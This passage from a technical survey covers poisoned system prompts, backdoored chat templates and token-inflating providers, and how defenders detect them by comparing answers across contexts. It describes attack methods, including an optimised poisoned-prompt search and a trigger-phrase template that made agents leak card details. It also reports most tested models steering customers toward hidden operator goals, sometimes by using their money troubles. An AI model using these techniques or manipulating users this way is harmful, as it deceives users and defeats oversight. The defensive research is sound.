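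This is the company's account, and VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* found it imprecise about the culprit and the technical details. If it is right, no user, web page or stored memory contributed to the failure. Opening a new chat would not have helped, because the new chat would have started from the same prompt.

Publishing a prompt helps only if the published copy is the one in use. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI attributing another episode, in July 2025, to an update in upstream code. Willison noticed that the history of xAI's published prompts did not contain a sentence that xAI had blamed for that episode and described as part of the system prompt.

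### Wrong answers on chosen questions

Grok's off-topic replies revealed the change within hours. An attacker can avoid detection for longer by making the poisoning conditional, as with the planted rule that affected only hotel searches. *PARASITE* (Pham and Le, 2025) describes an attacker who writes such a prompt and uploads it to a public marketplace, where people download ready-made system prompts for roles such as history tutor.

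The attacker wants a chosen answer *y*<sub>adv</sub> on each target question and the true answer *y*<sub>true</sub> on ordinary ones. He looks for the prompt *p* that minimises

average of −log *P*(*y*<sub>adv</sub> | *p*, *x*) over target questions + average of −log *P*(*y*<sub>true</sub> | *p*, *x*) over ordinary questions.

Each term is small when the model gives the corresponding answer a high probability, so a prompt that ruins the assistant in general makes the second term large. To be inconspicuous, the prompt must also not resemble the target question and must have low perplexity, meaning that a language model assigns its wording a high probability.

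The search needs access only to the model's answers and costs about two dollars per target. A helper model first rewrites the prompt several times, guided by the questions that the target model did not answer as the attacker wanted. A second stage removes each word in turn to find which ones matter, then changes those words slightly, often by introducing a typo, and keeps the changes that help. Without the typos, the attack on Qwen2.5-7B collapsed, and the model's F1 on ordinary questions fell from 62.8 to 22.6.

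F1 measures the word overlap between the model's answer and a reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 100. In one set of tests, any wrong answer to the target question counted as a successful attack. Pham and Le optimised each prompt on ten paraphrases of the target question and twenty ordinary questions. For the open models, they then tested it on 100 new paraphrases and 1,000 new ordinary questions. The table compares a hand-written prompt with the optimised one. Both columns give the overlap with the correct answer, so a successful attack keeps the middle column steady and lowers the last one.

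| Model | Ordinary questions | Target questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 68.2 → 71.4 | 99.3 → 52.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 69.2 → 61.0 | 99.6 → 69.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 73.1 → 63.8 | 54.0 → 33.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 85.0 → 66.8 | 96.5 → 32.7 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 52.1 → 44.0 | 100.0 → 28.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56.7 → 50.3 | 95.5 → 34.9 |

The attack didn't reduce GPT-4o mini's performance on ordinary questions, although that result is based on only ten target questions. Llama 2 13B lost 18 points on ordinary questions, and adding more of them to the optimisation didn't restore its score. A defender with a good general test might notice a loss of that size. All of these models were old by 2026, and the tests covered single questions, not conversations.

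When the attacker wants one particular wrong answer, Pham and Le combine the two aims in a single score,

Ψ = ½ (F1<sub>benign</sub> + F1<sub>malicious</sub>),

where the malicious part now measures the overlap with the attacker's answer. On questions with two options, Qwen2.5-7B reached 62.8 on the benign part and 73.0 on the malicious part, so Ψ was 67.9. A hand-written prompt got 50.0.

The two parts of the score have to be read separately because very different prompts can have the same average. A harmless prompt scores 50 if the model answers every ordinary question correctly and never gives the attacker's answer, and so does a prompt that makes the model always give the attacker's answer and get everything else wrong. Pham and Le also tested whether prompts tuned on two-option questions still worked when the model answered freely. Qwen2.5-7B reached 62.2 on the malicious part with the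 tuned prompt, but it had already reached 58.6 with the hand-written one, so optimisation raised the score by only 3.6 points.

Screening prompt text may not help much, since the automatic filters Pham and Le tried flagged fewer than 7% of their prompts.

### Altered chat templates

The stored system prompt can also be clean while the model receives something else. This can happen to anyone who downloads an open-weight model. A program called the chat template turns the list of messages into the single text that the model continues, and marks where each role begins. In GGUF, a common file format for such models, the template is in the same file as the weights. Community members, not the original developers, make many of the GGUF files that people use.

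Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, altered the template and left the weights alone. If *T*(*m*) is the text that the original template produces from the messages *m*, the altered template produces

*T*′(*m*) = hidden instruction + *T*(*m*), if the latest user message contains a trigger phrase;

*T*′(*m*) = *T*(*m*), otherwise.

The trigger is an everyday phrase that users are likely to type on their own, such as a request for precision. The hidden instruction is inserted before the operator's system prompt. Without the trigger, the final text is identical to the clean one, so the backdoor has no effect on the model. Even with the trigger, an operator who logs the messages his application sends will find nothing odd. To see the hidden instruction, he would have to log the text after the template has run.

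In one experiment, the hidden instruction told the model to answer factual questions with plausible errors. The researchers asked eighteen models 500 questions in each of four conditions, with the original or the altered template and with or without the phrase. Accuracy averaged 89.6% with the original template and no phrase, and 14.8% with the altered template and the phrase. The phrase alone or the altered template alone changed accuracy by less than two points on average. The wrong answers were fluent. For example, when asked what career Nikola Tesla's father had planned for him, a model answered medicine instead of the priesthood.

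The method also works on agents, though less evenly. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks, the attacker's goal succeeded in 69% of triggered runs with GPT-OSS-20B, 61% with Mistral-8B and 19% with Qwen3-8B. Fogel and colleagues attribute the low figure to Qwen's long reasoning, which often reached the length limit or dealt only with the user's task. In a separate demonstration, an agent bought two items in a mock shop. In all four triggered trials, it sent the customer's name, address and card details to the attacker and then completed the purchase normally.

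Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing such models, scanned the altered files and raised no warning. Comparing a template with the official one would reveal the extra lines, but it would also flag the many templates that companies customise for legitimate reasons.

### Operators who work against the customer

Sometimes the operator, rather than an intruder, gives the assistant a goal that the customer wouldn't like. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline customer who asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund and mentions that money is extremely tight. Without a hidden goal, the assistant recommended the refund in all 20 samples. With a system prompt instruction to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and cited her tight budget as the reason.

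The researchers repeated this with 15 models and 540 invented everyday decisions, each with two options. They asked each model for its choice 20 times without a goal and kept the decisions on which it clearly favoured one option. Then they made the other option the operator's goal and counted the replies that steered the customer towards it. Only the goal differed between the system prompts, so this test compares behaviour across contexts.

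Fourteen of the fifteen models pushed the operator's goal. The exception, GPT-6.1-sol, did so in 2.1% of replies or fewer under every instruction. Across the nine open models, the share of replies that pushed the goal rose from 13.9% without a goal in the prompt to 54.1% with one, and to 69.3% when the prompt also promised the assistant points for success. An instruction to hide the goal lowered the share to 26.2%. The Gemini models pushed an openly stated goal in 86.5% to 91.4% of replies.

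Jiang and colleagues also checked whether the models used customers' troubles to make a sale. They paired each customer who was short of money with one who said money was no issue. The stated goal raised the share of replies that turned the customer's remark into a sales argument by 10.4 percentage points more for customers who were short of money than for the others.

A hidden goal isn't always hostile. Shops have always promoted what they want to sell, and the option a model prefers by default isn't necessarily the best one for the customer. But the results show that most models will act on such a goal, and the customer can't repeat the experiment because she can't remove the goal from the prompt. Reading only the conversation doesn't help an outsider much either, since detectors trained on openly stated goals did little better than chance at telling which pushes came from a concealed one.

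### When the effect cancels out

Li and colleagues' definition of poisoning compares *f*(*s*\*, *x*) with *f*(*s*, *x*), so anyone who wants to apply it needs the clean prompt *s*. A store that tests a session by removing a doubtful review makes a different comparison. It has the poisoned prompt *s*\* on both sides, and any effect that *s*\* has regardless of the review drops out. Suppose these are the probabilities, again invented, that the assistant recommends Birch:

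| System prompt | With the planted review | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Poisoned to favour Birch | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.03 |

With the clean prompt, removing the review is enough to expose it. With the poisoned prompt, the difference is only 0.03, so a detector with any sensible threshold would pass the session. It would miss both the poisoned prompt and the review, because the assistant would recommend Birch even without the review. Only a comparison down the third column, 0.05 against 0.95, reveals the prompt's effect.

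The cancellation isn't always complete. A poisoned prompt might tell the assistant to believe any review that mentions leaks. Removing such a review would change the answer and raise an alarm, but the alarm would point to the review, which may be honest.

To expose a poisoned system prompt, the reference context needs a different system prompt. If the poisoning is conditional, the question also has to be one the attacker targeted. To expose an altered template, the reference has to use the original template and keep the trigger phrase in the question. Leaving out the system prompt, like emptying a memory store, would change the answers in healthy sessions too.

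A store that has kept a trusted copy of its prompt can use a checksum to compare that copy with the prompt in use before it runs any model, as Li and colleagues suggest. This catches later tampering, but if the prompt was already poisoned when the store downloaded it, it will match the saved copy.

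## Choosing a clean context for comparison

A comparison across contexts needs a reference context without the text an attacker planted. The defender usually doesn't know which text that is, or whether there is any, so they have to choose the reference by guessing where an attacker might have planted it. The comparison can find poisoning only if that guess is right.

### Cross-context divergence

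Cross-context divergence is

Δ = *D*( *P*(*a* | *c*<sub>s</sub>, *q*), *P*(*a* | *c*<sub>r</sub>, *q*) ).

Here *q* is the question, *c*<sub>s</sub> the suspect context, *c*<sub>r</sub> the reference context and *a* any answer the model might give. *P*(*a* | *c*, *q*) is the probability that the model gives answer *a* when it receives context *c* and then question *q*. For each context, these probabilities form a distribution over all possible answers, such as 90% Birch and 10% Alder. *D* measures the distance between the two distributions and is zero when they are identical.

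Here, *D* is the difference in the probability of recommending Birch. The next section covers how to choose *D*. In the invented figures for the store's clean system prompt, that probability was 0.90 with the planted review and 0.05 without it, so Δ = 0.85.

Any difference between the two contexts can raise Δ, whether or not poisoning caused it, while text in both tends to cancel out. The detector may therefore miss an attack if the planted text is also in the reference. It may also raise a false alarm if the reference is missing legitimate text from the session, as it did in session C5.

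### Six possible references

| Reference context | Poisoning it exposes | Poisoning it hides | Legitimate information it removes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty session, with only the question | In the system prompt, history or memory | In the weights or the chat template | Everything except the question | One short request |
| Same system prompt, no history | In documents, tool outputs and earlier turns | In the system prompt, and in memory if the application reloads it | The user's requirements and all earlier turns | One fairly short request |
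| History without untrusted passages | In the removed passages | In the system prompt, and in replies that repeat the planted claim | Honest text from the same sources | A nearly full-length request, and a record of where each passage came from |
| Filler of the same length as the history | In the history | In the system prompt, if it stays | All earlier turns | A full-length request |
| Trusted copy of the system prompt, same history | In the system prompt, if the change came after the copy | In the history, or in the prompt before the copy | Legitimate updates to the prompt | A full-length request, and safe storage for the copy |
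| Different model, same context | In the first model's weights, and any plant that only the first model follows | Any plant that both models follow | None | The second model's price, and many harmless disagreements |

The costs are for one answer, and the defender usually needs several from each context.

An empty session removes more places where poison could be than any other clean context, but it is of little use for checking the boot recommendation. Without the shopper's budget or her need for waterproofing in its context, the model may recommend a third pair or reply with a question about what she wants them for, whether or not the original session was poisoned. An empty session suits questions whose answers don't depend on the conversation, such as what the capital of France is.

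For the shopper's question, the store would do better to keep the system prompt, her messages and the product database, and to leave out the reviews and any assistant reply that draws on them. This also removes honest reviews, so the answer may change for legitimate reasons. The store could limit that loss by removing the reviews of only one product at a time, but this would take more requests.

Using a different model for the comparison helps only if the two models respond differently to the planted content, as Llama-3.1-8B and the Qwen models did to false facts in the persistence experiments. Two models may well agree on a false claim about a pair of boots, because neither can check the claim against its training.

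Poisoning in two places can escape a test that changes one part at a time. Suppose the system prompt and a review both favour Birch, and the assistant recommends it with probability 0.98. In the earlier invented figures, removing only the review lowers this to 0.95. Restoring only the clean prompt lowers it to 0.90. Neither change alone lowers the probability much, because either poisoned part is enough to mislead the assistant. Making both changes lowers it to 0.05. A store with a trusted copy of its prompt should therefore include a reference that changes both parts, even though a large Δ then won't show which part was responsible.

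### Asking in a copy of the session

Once the defender has a reference, they need a way to ask the question without disturbing the customer's session. *CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu et al., 2026) describes a procedure for this called snapshot-then-probe, and uses it to study whether long coding sessions change a model's manner. For example, a model may say in a fresh chat that it has no preferences, but name Python as its favourite language after hours of debugging.

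The procedure works as follows:

1. Copy the session up to a chosen point.
2. In the copy, add a sentence that sets the current task aside, and then the probe question.
3. Record the answer and discard the copy. The original session continues as if nobody had asked.
4. Put the same question after meaningless filler text with the same length and the same pattern of turns as the real session.
5. Score both answers and subtract.

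A question asked in the session itself would become part of the context and could change everything that follows. In a poisoned session, it could also trigger a dormant instruction, as any reply did in the attack on Copilot's memory. For the same reason, a defender should disconnect the copied session from live tools, so that a probe can't place an order or write to memory.

The filler is there because a long context can change a model's answers whatever it contains. Since both contexts are equally long, length alone can't explain a difference between them. Ding and colleagues scored each answer from 0 to 3, where 3 is the reserved manner of a standard assistant and 0 is a frank personal opinion. Their drift gap is

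Δ = average over the questions of (score after filler − score after the real session).

Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, averaged 2.23 after filler and 1.40 after a real coding session, a gap of 0.83. Of the 23 models the researchers tested on this session, 17 had a gap of at least 0.30. The session was ordinary work donated by a volunteer, and the researchers had planted nothing in it. A detector that used filler as its reference could easily have flagged such a gap as an attack.

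The size of the gap depended heavily on the reference. In Ding and colleagues' larger study of 57 donated sessions, the gap was 0.68 against a context with no history and 0.20 against filler. When they replaced the real session with an unrelated one, or shuffled its content, the difference was within 0.02 of zero. The shift evidently came from real work in general rather than anything particular to one session. The sizes are less certain than the pattern, because the average gap against filler ranged from −0.12 to +0.17 depending on which of five models judged it.

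The store could also compare the suspect session with another customer's long chat about shoes, if it has good reason to think that chat is clean. This would account for the ordinary effects of a long chat on the subject. The other chat wouldn't contain this shopper's requirements, so it is more useful for checking the assistant's general conduct than for checking which boots it recommends.

Session length doesn't explain the effect either. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap was already 0.68 at the first step, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed almost none at step 5 and 0.68 by step 25. Claude Opus 4.1 showed no clear gap in the first 1,500 steps. A store that changes its model would have to measure again how far healthy sessions normally differ from the reference.

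In one of the follow-up experiments, 1,440 answers from Claude Sonnet 5 cost $50.65, or about 3.5 cents each. At that price, comparing two contexts with twenty answers from each would cost about $1.40. That is probably too expensive for every sale of boots, but not for a session that has already aroused suspicion.

### Keeping the same system prompt

Keeping the same system prompt in both contexts prevents many false alarms, because harmless system prompts also change a model's answers. However, if the shared prompt is itself poisoned, the comparison can miss it.

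*The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this benefit while studying a different kind of fraud. Many companies sell access to language models and charge by the output token, so a dishonest one can earn more by making the answers longer, for example by hiding an instruction in the system prompt or altering the model. In tests on four open-weight models, each of five such methods made answers more than ten times as long on average, while accuracy fell by only 1.9 percentage points.

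The customer can't see or remove the provider's system prompt, so he can't build a clean reference. Chen and colleagues instead have him send each question twice, once unchanged and once with a request for a longer answer. An honest service will normally give a much longer answer to the second version, but a service that already inflates its answers has little room to lengthen them further.

If *L*<sub>0</sub> is the length of the plain answer in tokens and *L*<sub>1</sub> the length of the answer to the extended question, the relative increase is

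*R* = max(*L*<sub>1</sub> − *L*<sub>0</sub>, 0) / (*L*<sub>0</sub> + 1).

A question scores two points if the answer didn't get longer, one point if it got longer but *R* is at most 0.60, and zero otherwise. If an honest service's answer goes from 50 tokens to 200, *R* is 150/51, or about 2.9, and the score is zero. A dishonest service's answer might go from 600 tokens to 660, which gives an *R* of about 0.10 and a score of one. The audit asks 20 questions, adds up the three highest scores and raises an alarm if the total is three or more, so a single odd answer can't trigger the alarm.

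Both requests pass through the same system prompt. If an instruction to be polite adds 15 tokens to every answer, the difference is (*L*<sub>1</sub> + 15) − (*L*<sub>0</sub> + 15), which equals *L*<sub>1</sub> − *L*<sub>0</sub>. Real prompts don't add the same number of tokens to every answer, so their effect cancels only approximately. Chen and colleagues tested this with two harmless prompts, one telling the model to be helpful and the other forbidding hateful or violent content. They compared the audit with two other methods. One compares the service's answers with those of a trusted model on the customer's own machine, and the other compares the lengths of the service's answers with those of past answers. The table gives the false-positive rates, averaged over the four models.

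| Provider's system prompt | Paired questions | Trusted local model | Past answer lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02% | 5.1% | 0.05% |
| Be helpful | 1.8% | 37.0% | 26.3% |
| Avoid harmful content | 0.7% | 35.0% | 25.7% |

The averages hide large differences between models. With Ministral-3-14B, both of the other methods flagged nearly every honest service that used a harmless prompt, while with Qwen3-14B the prompt hardly increased the number they flagged. The worst result for the paired questions was 7.3%, with Qwen3-32B and the helpful prompt. For some models, a single bland sentence in the system prompt made two plausible references useless. A store that left its own much longer prompt out of the reference could expect similar problems.

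Chen and colleagues also detected the hidden instruction itself, even though it was in both requests. The instruction changed how the model responded to the request for more length, so its effect didn't cancel out. The audit raised an alarm 85.1% of the time on average across services that inflate from none to all of their answers, compared with 71.7% for the local model and 66.7% for past lengths.

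A store that suspected its prompt favoured Birch could try something similar by adding a sentence in praise of Birch to the question and checking whether the recommendation changed. But the recommendation would also stay the same if the assistant had good reasons to recommend Birch. The length audit has a milder version of this problem, since some services may be naturally wordy. It flagged 7 of 15 commercial services, and nobody outside those companies knows whether any of the seven inflates its answers.

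### Which question to ask

A good reference helps only if the question brings out the effect of the long session. When Ding and colleagues asked their models factual questions such as "What is 7 times 8?", the gap was exactly zero on 21 of 22 models, and missing answers explained the exception. On six models that drifted, questions such as "Who are you?" gave an average gap of 0.09, and questions such as "Are we friends?" gave 0.63. A defender who had asked only about arithmetic and capitals would have concluded that the long session made no difference.

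The user's live question is useful for comparison because, if a plant is about to mislead the shopper in turn 9, it must affect the answer to the question she asks in that turn. This matters most for conditional poisoning. However, the store learns of the problem only when she is waiting for an answer, and it has no record of how much healthy sessions usually differ on that exact question.

Fixed probes solve the second problem, because the store can try them on many clean sessions in advance. They can also reveal a plant before it does any harm. But an attacker who knows the probes can write a plant that doesn't change the answers to them. The store could instead predict the shopper's later questions. After the reviews arrive in turn 2, it can ask in a copy of the session which boots she should buy, seven turns before she asks.

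The wording around a probe also affects the answer. Ding and colleagues tested this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 by leaving out the sentence that sets the coding task aside. The sentence lowered the score by 0.26 after the real session and by about 0.30 after filler, so the gap was about 1.1 with it and 1.18 without it. If they had used the sentence in only one of the two contexts, the measured gap would have included the sentence's own effect.

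Where an adversary controls the service, a probe should also look like ordinary traffic, so Chen and colleagues send their two requests separately. If the provider recognised the request for a longer answer and stopped inflating that answer, the increase between the two responses would be smaller and the alarm more likely. To avoid detection, the provider would have to recognise the plain question as part of a test, but that question looks like any other.

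### Known-answer tests

A known-answer test needs no second run. The application gives the model a secret key, tells it to repeat the key, and includes the untrusted text in the same request. The text passes if the model returns the key; otherwise, something in the text has presumably overridden the instruction. The defender already knows the distribution in the reference context, because without the untrusted text the model should return the key almost every time.

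In *BASIS*, Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared this test with other detectors on six open-weight models. They used four tasks, including judging the mood of a text and translating it, and hid instructions in some of the inputs. The test's AUROC for telling attacked inputs from clean ones was 0.98 on Gemma2-2B and Mistral-Nemo, 0.61 on Llama3.1-8B, and 0.50, no better than chance, on all three Qwen3 models.

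They conclude that the test measures how susceptible a model is to injection, not whether an injection is present. A model that is easy to hijack fails to return the key when someone attacks it. A model that resists the attack still returns the key, so the test can't distinguish attacked inputs from clean ones.

For many purposes, this objection matters little. A store mainly wants to know whether a planted review has changed the recommendation, and Qin and colleagues argue that a detector shouldn't block attacks that the model would have withstood. The same objection applies to any comparison of behaviour, as in session P5. The objection does matter to a security team that wants to find the attacker, or to a store that plans to use the same reviews with another model.

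However, their results point to a more serious weakness. When the task was to judge the mood of a text, Qwen3-8B followed the hidden instruction in 178 of 500 attacked inputs with one weakly worded system instruction, and in 265 of 500 with another. The known-answer test did no better than chance on that task too, even though the model was plainly susceptible in those settings. A model can apparently still return the key when an attacker has taken control of how it judges the text.

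In the boot store example, a false claim that Alder's seams leak gives the model no reason to withhold a key, and neither does an instruction that applies only when someone asks about boots. In both cases the review would pass the known-answer test, and the assistant would go on to recommend Birch. The test is a quick first check for crude instructions that take over whatever the model is doing, but it can't replace asking the model about the boots.

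### Asking the model about its own history

Asking the model whether anyone has tampered with the conversation would take even less compute. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can tell their own earlier replies from ones that someone else has inserted or edited. Researchers call such inserted text a prefill.

In their most controlled experiment, they took conversations from two public collections and, in most of them, replaced one of the assistant's turns with text from another source. They then asked 14 models to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely it was that this turn came from somewhere else. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an AUROC of 0.80. GPT-5.2 reached 0.66, and three older OpenAI models scored below 0.5, so they tended to rate the genuine turns as more suspicious than the replaced ones.

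When Wang and colleagues asked the 14 models to continue the conversation, without asking about tampering, each model mentioned it in fewer than 1% of cases. In one example, they inserted a passage about a software package into a conversation about a Holocaust denier. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the likelihood of tampering at 100 when asked, but otherwise continued as if the passage weren't there. A defender therefore can't assume the history is sound just because the model doesn't mention tampering.

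Asking the model also has problems. The question named the suspect turn, which a defender often can't do. The models that were best at judging a turn were poor at identifying which of its sentences someone else had written. Answers depended on the wording, too. Warning models that someone might have edited their replies made them catch more edits but also flag more unedited conversations.

Some of the apparent skill at recognising their own replies came from irrelevant clues. The testing software had left hidden formatting tags in some replies, and Claude Opus 4.5 cited these tags as evidence that it hadn't written them. Removing the tags changed the results considerably. In tests on programming work, Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly everything, including most of its own successful attempts.

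Behaviour sometimes revealed an edit that the model didn't report. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues found harmless either-or questions, such as indie games or blockbusters, on which a model always chose the same side. They then invented an earlier reply choosing the other side and asked the model for a final answer. In 28% of these conversations, Claude Opus 4.5 went back to its usual choice but still claimed the invented reply as its own. In only 4% did it disown the reply but keep the reply's choice. A defender who compared the model's final answers with its usual ones would have noticed a discrepancy in many conversations where asking the model directly would have missed the edit.

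All of this concerns forged or edited replies. But Birch's planted review came in through a tool, and the assistant wrote everything the history attributes to it. It could truthfully say that nobody had altered its replies if asked.

If a store makes a clean history by rewriting the assistant's remark about leaks, it attributes words to the model that the model didn't write, and the model may respond to the edit as well as to the missing claim. In the experiment, edits that went against a model's usual choice had much more effect than those that agreed with it. Removing the whole exchange is safer, as is running the shopper's messages again without the review and letting the model write new replies. Rerunning the messages takes one request per turn, and it fails if she later refers to something that the new replies don't contain.

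## Measuring the difference and setting an alarm threshold

After running the shopper's question in both contexts, the store has two sets of answers. It must still choose the distance *D* used in the definition of cross-context divergence, and a value of Δ above which it raises an alarm. Several distances work well, but the threshold is harder to set because healthy sessions also differ from their references, sometimes by as much as poisoned ones.

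### Counting the answers

The simplest measure is whether the assistant gives the same answer in both contexts. It requires only the text of the replies and a way to extract which boots each one recommends. But comparing one reply from each context isn't enough. If an unpoisoned assistant recommends Alder nine times out of ten in either context, two replies will differ by chance 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), and a detector that flags every difference will produce a false positive each time.

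Suppose instead that the store takes 20 replies from each context and gets these invented counts:

| Context | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 18 | 2 |
| Suspect | 9 | 11 |

The share of replies recommending Alder falls from 90% to 45%. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a gap at least this large if the context made no difference. Imagine writing the 40 answers on cards, 27 for Alder and 13 for Birch, then shuffling them and dealing two hands of 20. The hands are at least as uneven as the real counts if either one gets 18, 19 or 20 Alder cards. With C(*n*, *k*) for the number of ways to choose *k* cards from *n*, the probability is

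*p* = 2 × [C(20,18) C(20,9) + C(20,19) C(20,8) + C(20,20) C(20,7)] / C(40,27) ≈ 0.006.

Only about 6 deals in 1,000 would be this uneven, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap.

### Asking a judge model

Replies are often harder to sort. An assistant may recommend Alder for wet trails and Birch for dry ones, or praise both pairs without choosing. The store can use a second model to identify the boots each reply recommends, or to decide whether two replies mean the same thing. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) used a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to make tens of millions of such decisions in *Is This Your Final Answer?*.

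A judge needs no extra access to the store's model, but it makes mistakes. If it mixes up the two boots in one reply out of 20 in either context, the 45-point gap shrinks to about 40 points. Mistakes that depend on the context are worse, because they can create a gap where there is none. The store should therefore hide from the judge which context each reply came from. It should also accept only a product name as the verdict, because a reply can repeat planted text and bring it into the judge's context.

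### KL divergence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence gives more weight to answers that the reference context makes unlikely. If *S*(*a*) is the probability of answer *a* in the suspect context and *R*(*a*) its probability in the reference, the divergence from suspect to reference is

KL(*S* ‖ *R*) = sum over all answers *a* of *S*(*a*) × ln[*S*(*a*) / *R*(*a*)].

For the counts above,

0.45 × ln(0.45/0.90) + 0.55 × ln(0.55/0.10) ≈ −0.31 + 0.94 ≈ 0.63 nats,

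where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Swapping the two contexts gives 0.45 nats, so a defender has to pick one direction and keep to it. The first suits this purpose, since it is large when the suspect context often produces an answer that the reference rarely does.

In small samples, the estimated KL divergence can be infinite even when the replies barely differ. Suppose all 20 reference replies recommend Alder, while 19 of the 20 suspect replies recommend Alder and one recommends Birch. Birch has an estimated probability of zero in the reference, so the estimated divergence is infinite. Adding half a reply to every count brings it down to about 0.03 nats. More data also helps. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (Kumar, Flint and colleagues, 2026), a study of how context affects pronouns, used at least 200 valid answers in each setting to compute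 KL divergences.

A defender who can see token probabilities needs far fewer replies. If the assistant has to begin its reply with the name of the boots, one request per context gives the probabilities of "Alder" and "Birch". If the model reasons before answering, the defender still needs several runs, because the probabilities depend on the reasoning written in each run.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

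Counting and KL divergence both need a list of possible answers. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can compare the replies as they stand. It uses a kernel *k*, a function that scores how alike two replies are. If *y* and *y*′ are separate replies from the suspect context and *z* and *z*′ separate replies from the reference,

MMD = average *k*(*y*, *y*′) + average *k*(*z*, *z*′) − 2 × average *k*(*y*, *z*).

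When the context makes no difference, replies from different contexts are as alike as replies from the same one, so the terms roughly cancel. The kernel determines which differences count. With a kernel that scores 1 if both replies recommend the same boots and 0 otherwise, the 40 replies above give 0.48 + 0.81 − 2 × 0.46 = 0.37.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used MMD to check whether companies that sell access to Meta's Llama models serve the original model or an altered one. Their best kernel counts the positions at which two replies have the same token. They turn the distance into a *p*-value by simulation, and one of their methods, the permutation test, works as follows:

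1. Compute the MMD between the two sets of replies.
2. Pool the replies, shuffle them and split them at random into two sets of the original sizes.
3. Compute the MMD between the new sets.
4. Repeat the last two steps many times, for example 1,000.
5. Take as *p* the share of shuffles with an MMD at least as large as the original one.

Fisher's test uses the same procedure but counts every possible shuffle instead of a random selection. The shuffles need no further replies from the model, so they use only computing time.

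In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of 10 replies per prompt from each side, the test detected altered models with a median probability of 77.4%, and its false-positive rate was close to 5%. Detection rates varied widely. The test always detected an 8-bit compressed version of Llama-3 70B, but it flagged the same compression of Llama-3.1 8B only 8% of the time, barely above its false-positive rate. It was also weak against 16-bit versions, and it lost power when the researchers compared characters instead of tokens, as outsiders often must. An audit of a commercial service cost less than $1, and 11 of 31 services failed the test.

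These figures don't carry over directly to poisoned sessions. An altered model tends to change replies to many prompts slightly, whereas a planted review may completely change the reply to one question, so the store should spend its samples on that question. The kernel that compares positions may not suit this task either, because one extra word at the start of a reply shifts every later word. A different greeting could then increase the distance more than a different boot recommendation. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate link between MMD and differences in accuracy on programming tasks (*R*² = 0.39), so a large distance doesn't necessarily mean that anything important has changed.

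| Measure | Access | Replies from each context | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer agreement | Text | About 20 for a large effect on one question | Works only if answers are short or easy to sort |
| Judge's verdict | Text and a second model | The same, plus the judge's own calls | The judge's mistakes |
| KL divergence | Text or token probabilities | 200 or more from text; one or a few with probabilities | One rare answer can dominate |
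| MMD with permutation test | Text, preferably as tokens | 250 over 25 prompts for Gao and colleagues; 30 on one question for Wu and colleagues | The kernel may respond mostly to wording |

The distance formula may matter less than what the store compares. Wu and colleagues got largely the same results when they replaced MMD with a simpler distance between the same two sets of answers.

### Differences without an attack

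The *p*-value of 0.006 is good evidence that the suspect context changed the recommendation, but it isn't evidence of an attack. If five honest buyers had complained about leaking seams, removing their reviews could have produced the same counts. A smaller *p*-value wouldn't show an attack either, because the *p*-value also depends on the number of replies. With 10,000 replies from each context, a harmless drop from 90% to 88% would give a *p*-value below 0.00001. To judge whether a gap is suspicious, the store has to know how large the gaps are in clean sessions.

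A single added sentence can change some of a model's answers. Kumar and colleagues gave five open-weight models 360 sentences with a missing pronoun, such as one in which a mechanic tells a customer that "he" or "she" has finished the repair. They then added a sentence before each one with a pronoun for the other person, in this case the customer. The customer's gender has no bearing on the mechanic's, but the added pronoun shifted all five models' choices, in some cases drastically. Unrelated sentences, such as "The sky is blue", also had some effect, though usually a smaller one.

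Kumar and colleagues also tested whether a simple habit, such as repeating the last pronoun, could explain the shifts. It couldn't explain them for 19% to 52% of the sentence pairs, depending on the model, and those pairs differed between models. If this is true of other tasks, a store can't measure one standard context effect and subtract it from every score. However, the task was an extreme case because the models had no good reason to prefer either pronoun, and context should shift a better-supported answer less.

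Wu and colleagues found this pattern in a broader set of questions. Before each question, they put a neutral sentence on the same topic, such as a remark about tourists at a castle before a sum about visitors to Buckingham Palace. They compared 30 answers with the sentence to 30 without it. In an earlier trial, they had found that estimates settled after about 20. The main study covered 16 models and six benchmarks, from arithmetic to programming.

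Answers that shifted more were more often wrong. The size of the shift distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.92 on arithmetic problems and 0.82 on short factual questions, but only 0.60 on high-school statistics. On the statistics questions, the changes in models' overall accuracy after sentences were added centred on zero, so a store that monitored only average accuracy could miss such shifts.

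A harmless change can produce a large Δ on a question the model is unsure about, but very little on a well-known fact. A single threshold for all questions would therefore mostly flag the hard ones.

The model's own earlier replies can have a much larger effect. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) used 48 maths problems from the Lost in Conversation benchmark, in which the user reveals each problem piece by piece, here over four to nine turns. The model received the whole dialogue in one condition and the same user messages without its own replies in the other, which Şenol calls the fresh prefix. The table shows how often the final answer was right in each condition.

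| Model | Without its earlier replies | With its earlier replies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90% | 69% |
| Llama-4 Scout | 96% | 85% |
| Mistral-7B | 35% | 6% |

The difference for Llama-4 Scout could be chance, but the other two are statistically significant, even though nothing had been planted in the sessions. Mistral-7B tended to keep asking for more information at the last turn when its earlier requests were in the context. Gaps of this kind are to be expected in healthy sessions when a store leaves the assistant's replies out of its reference.

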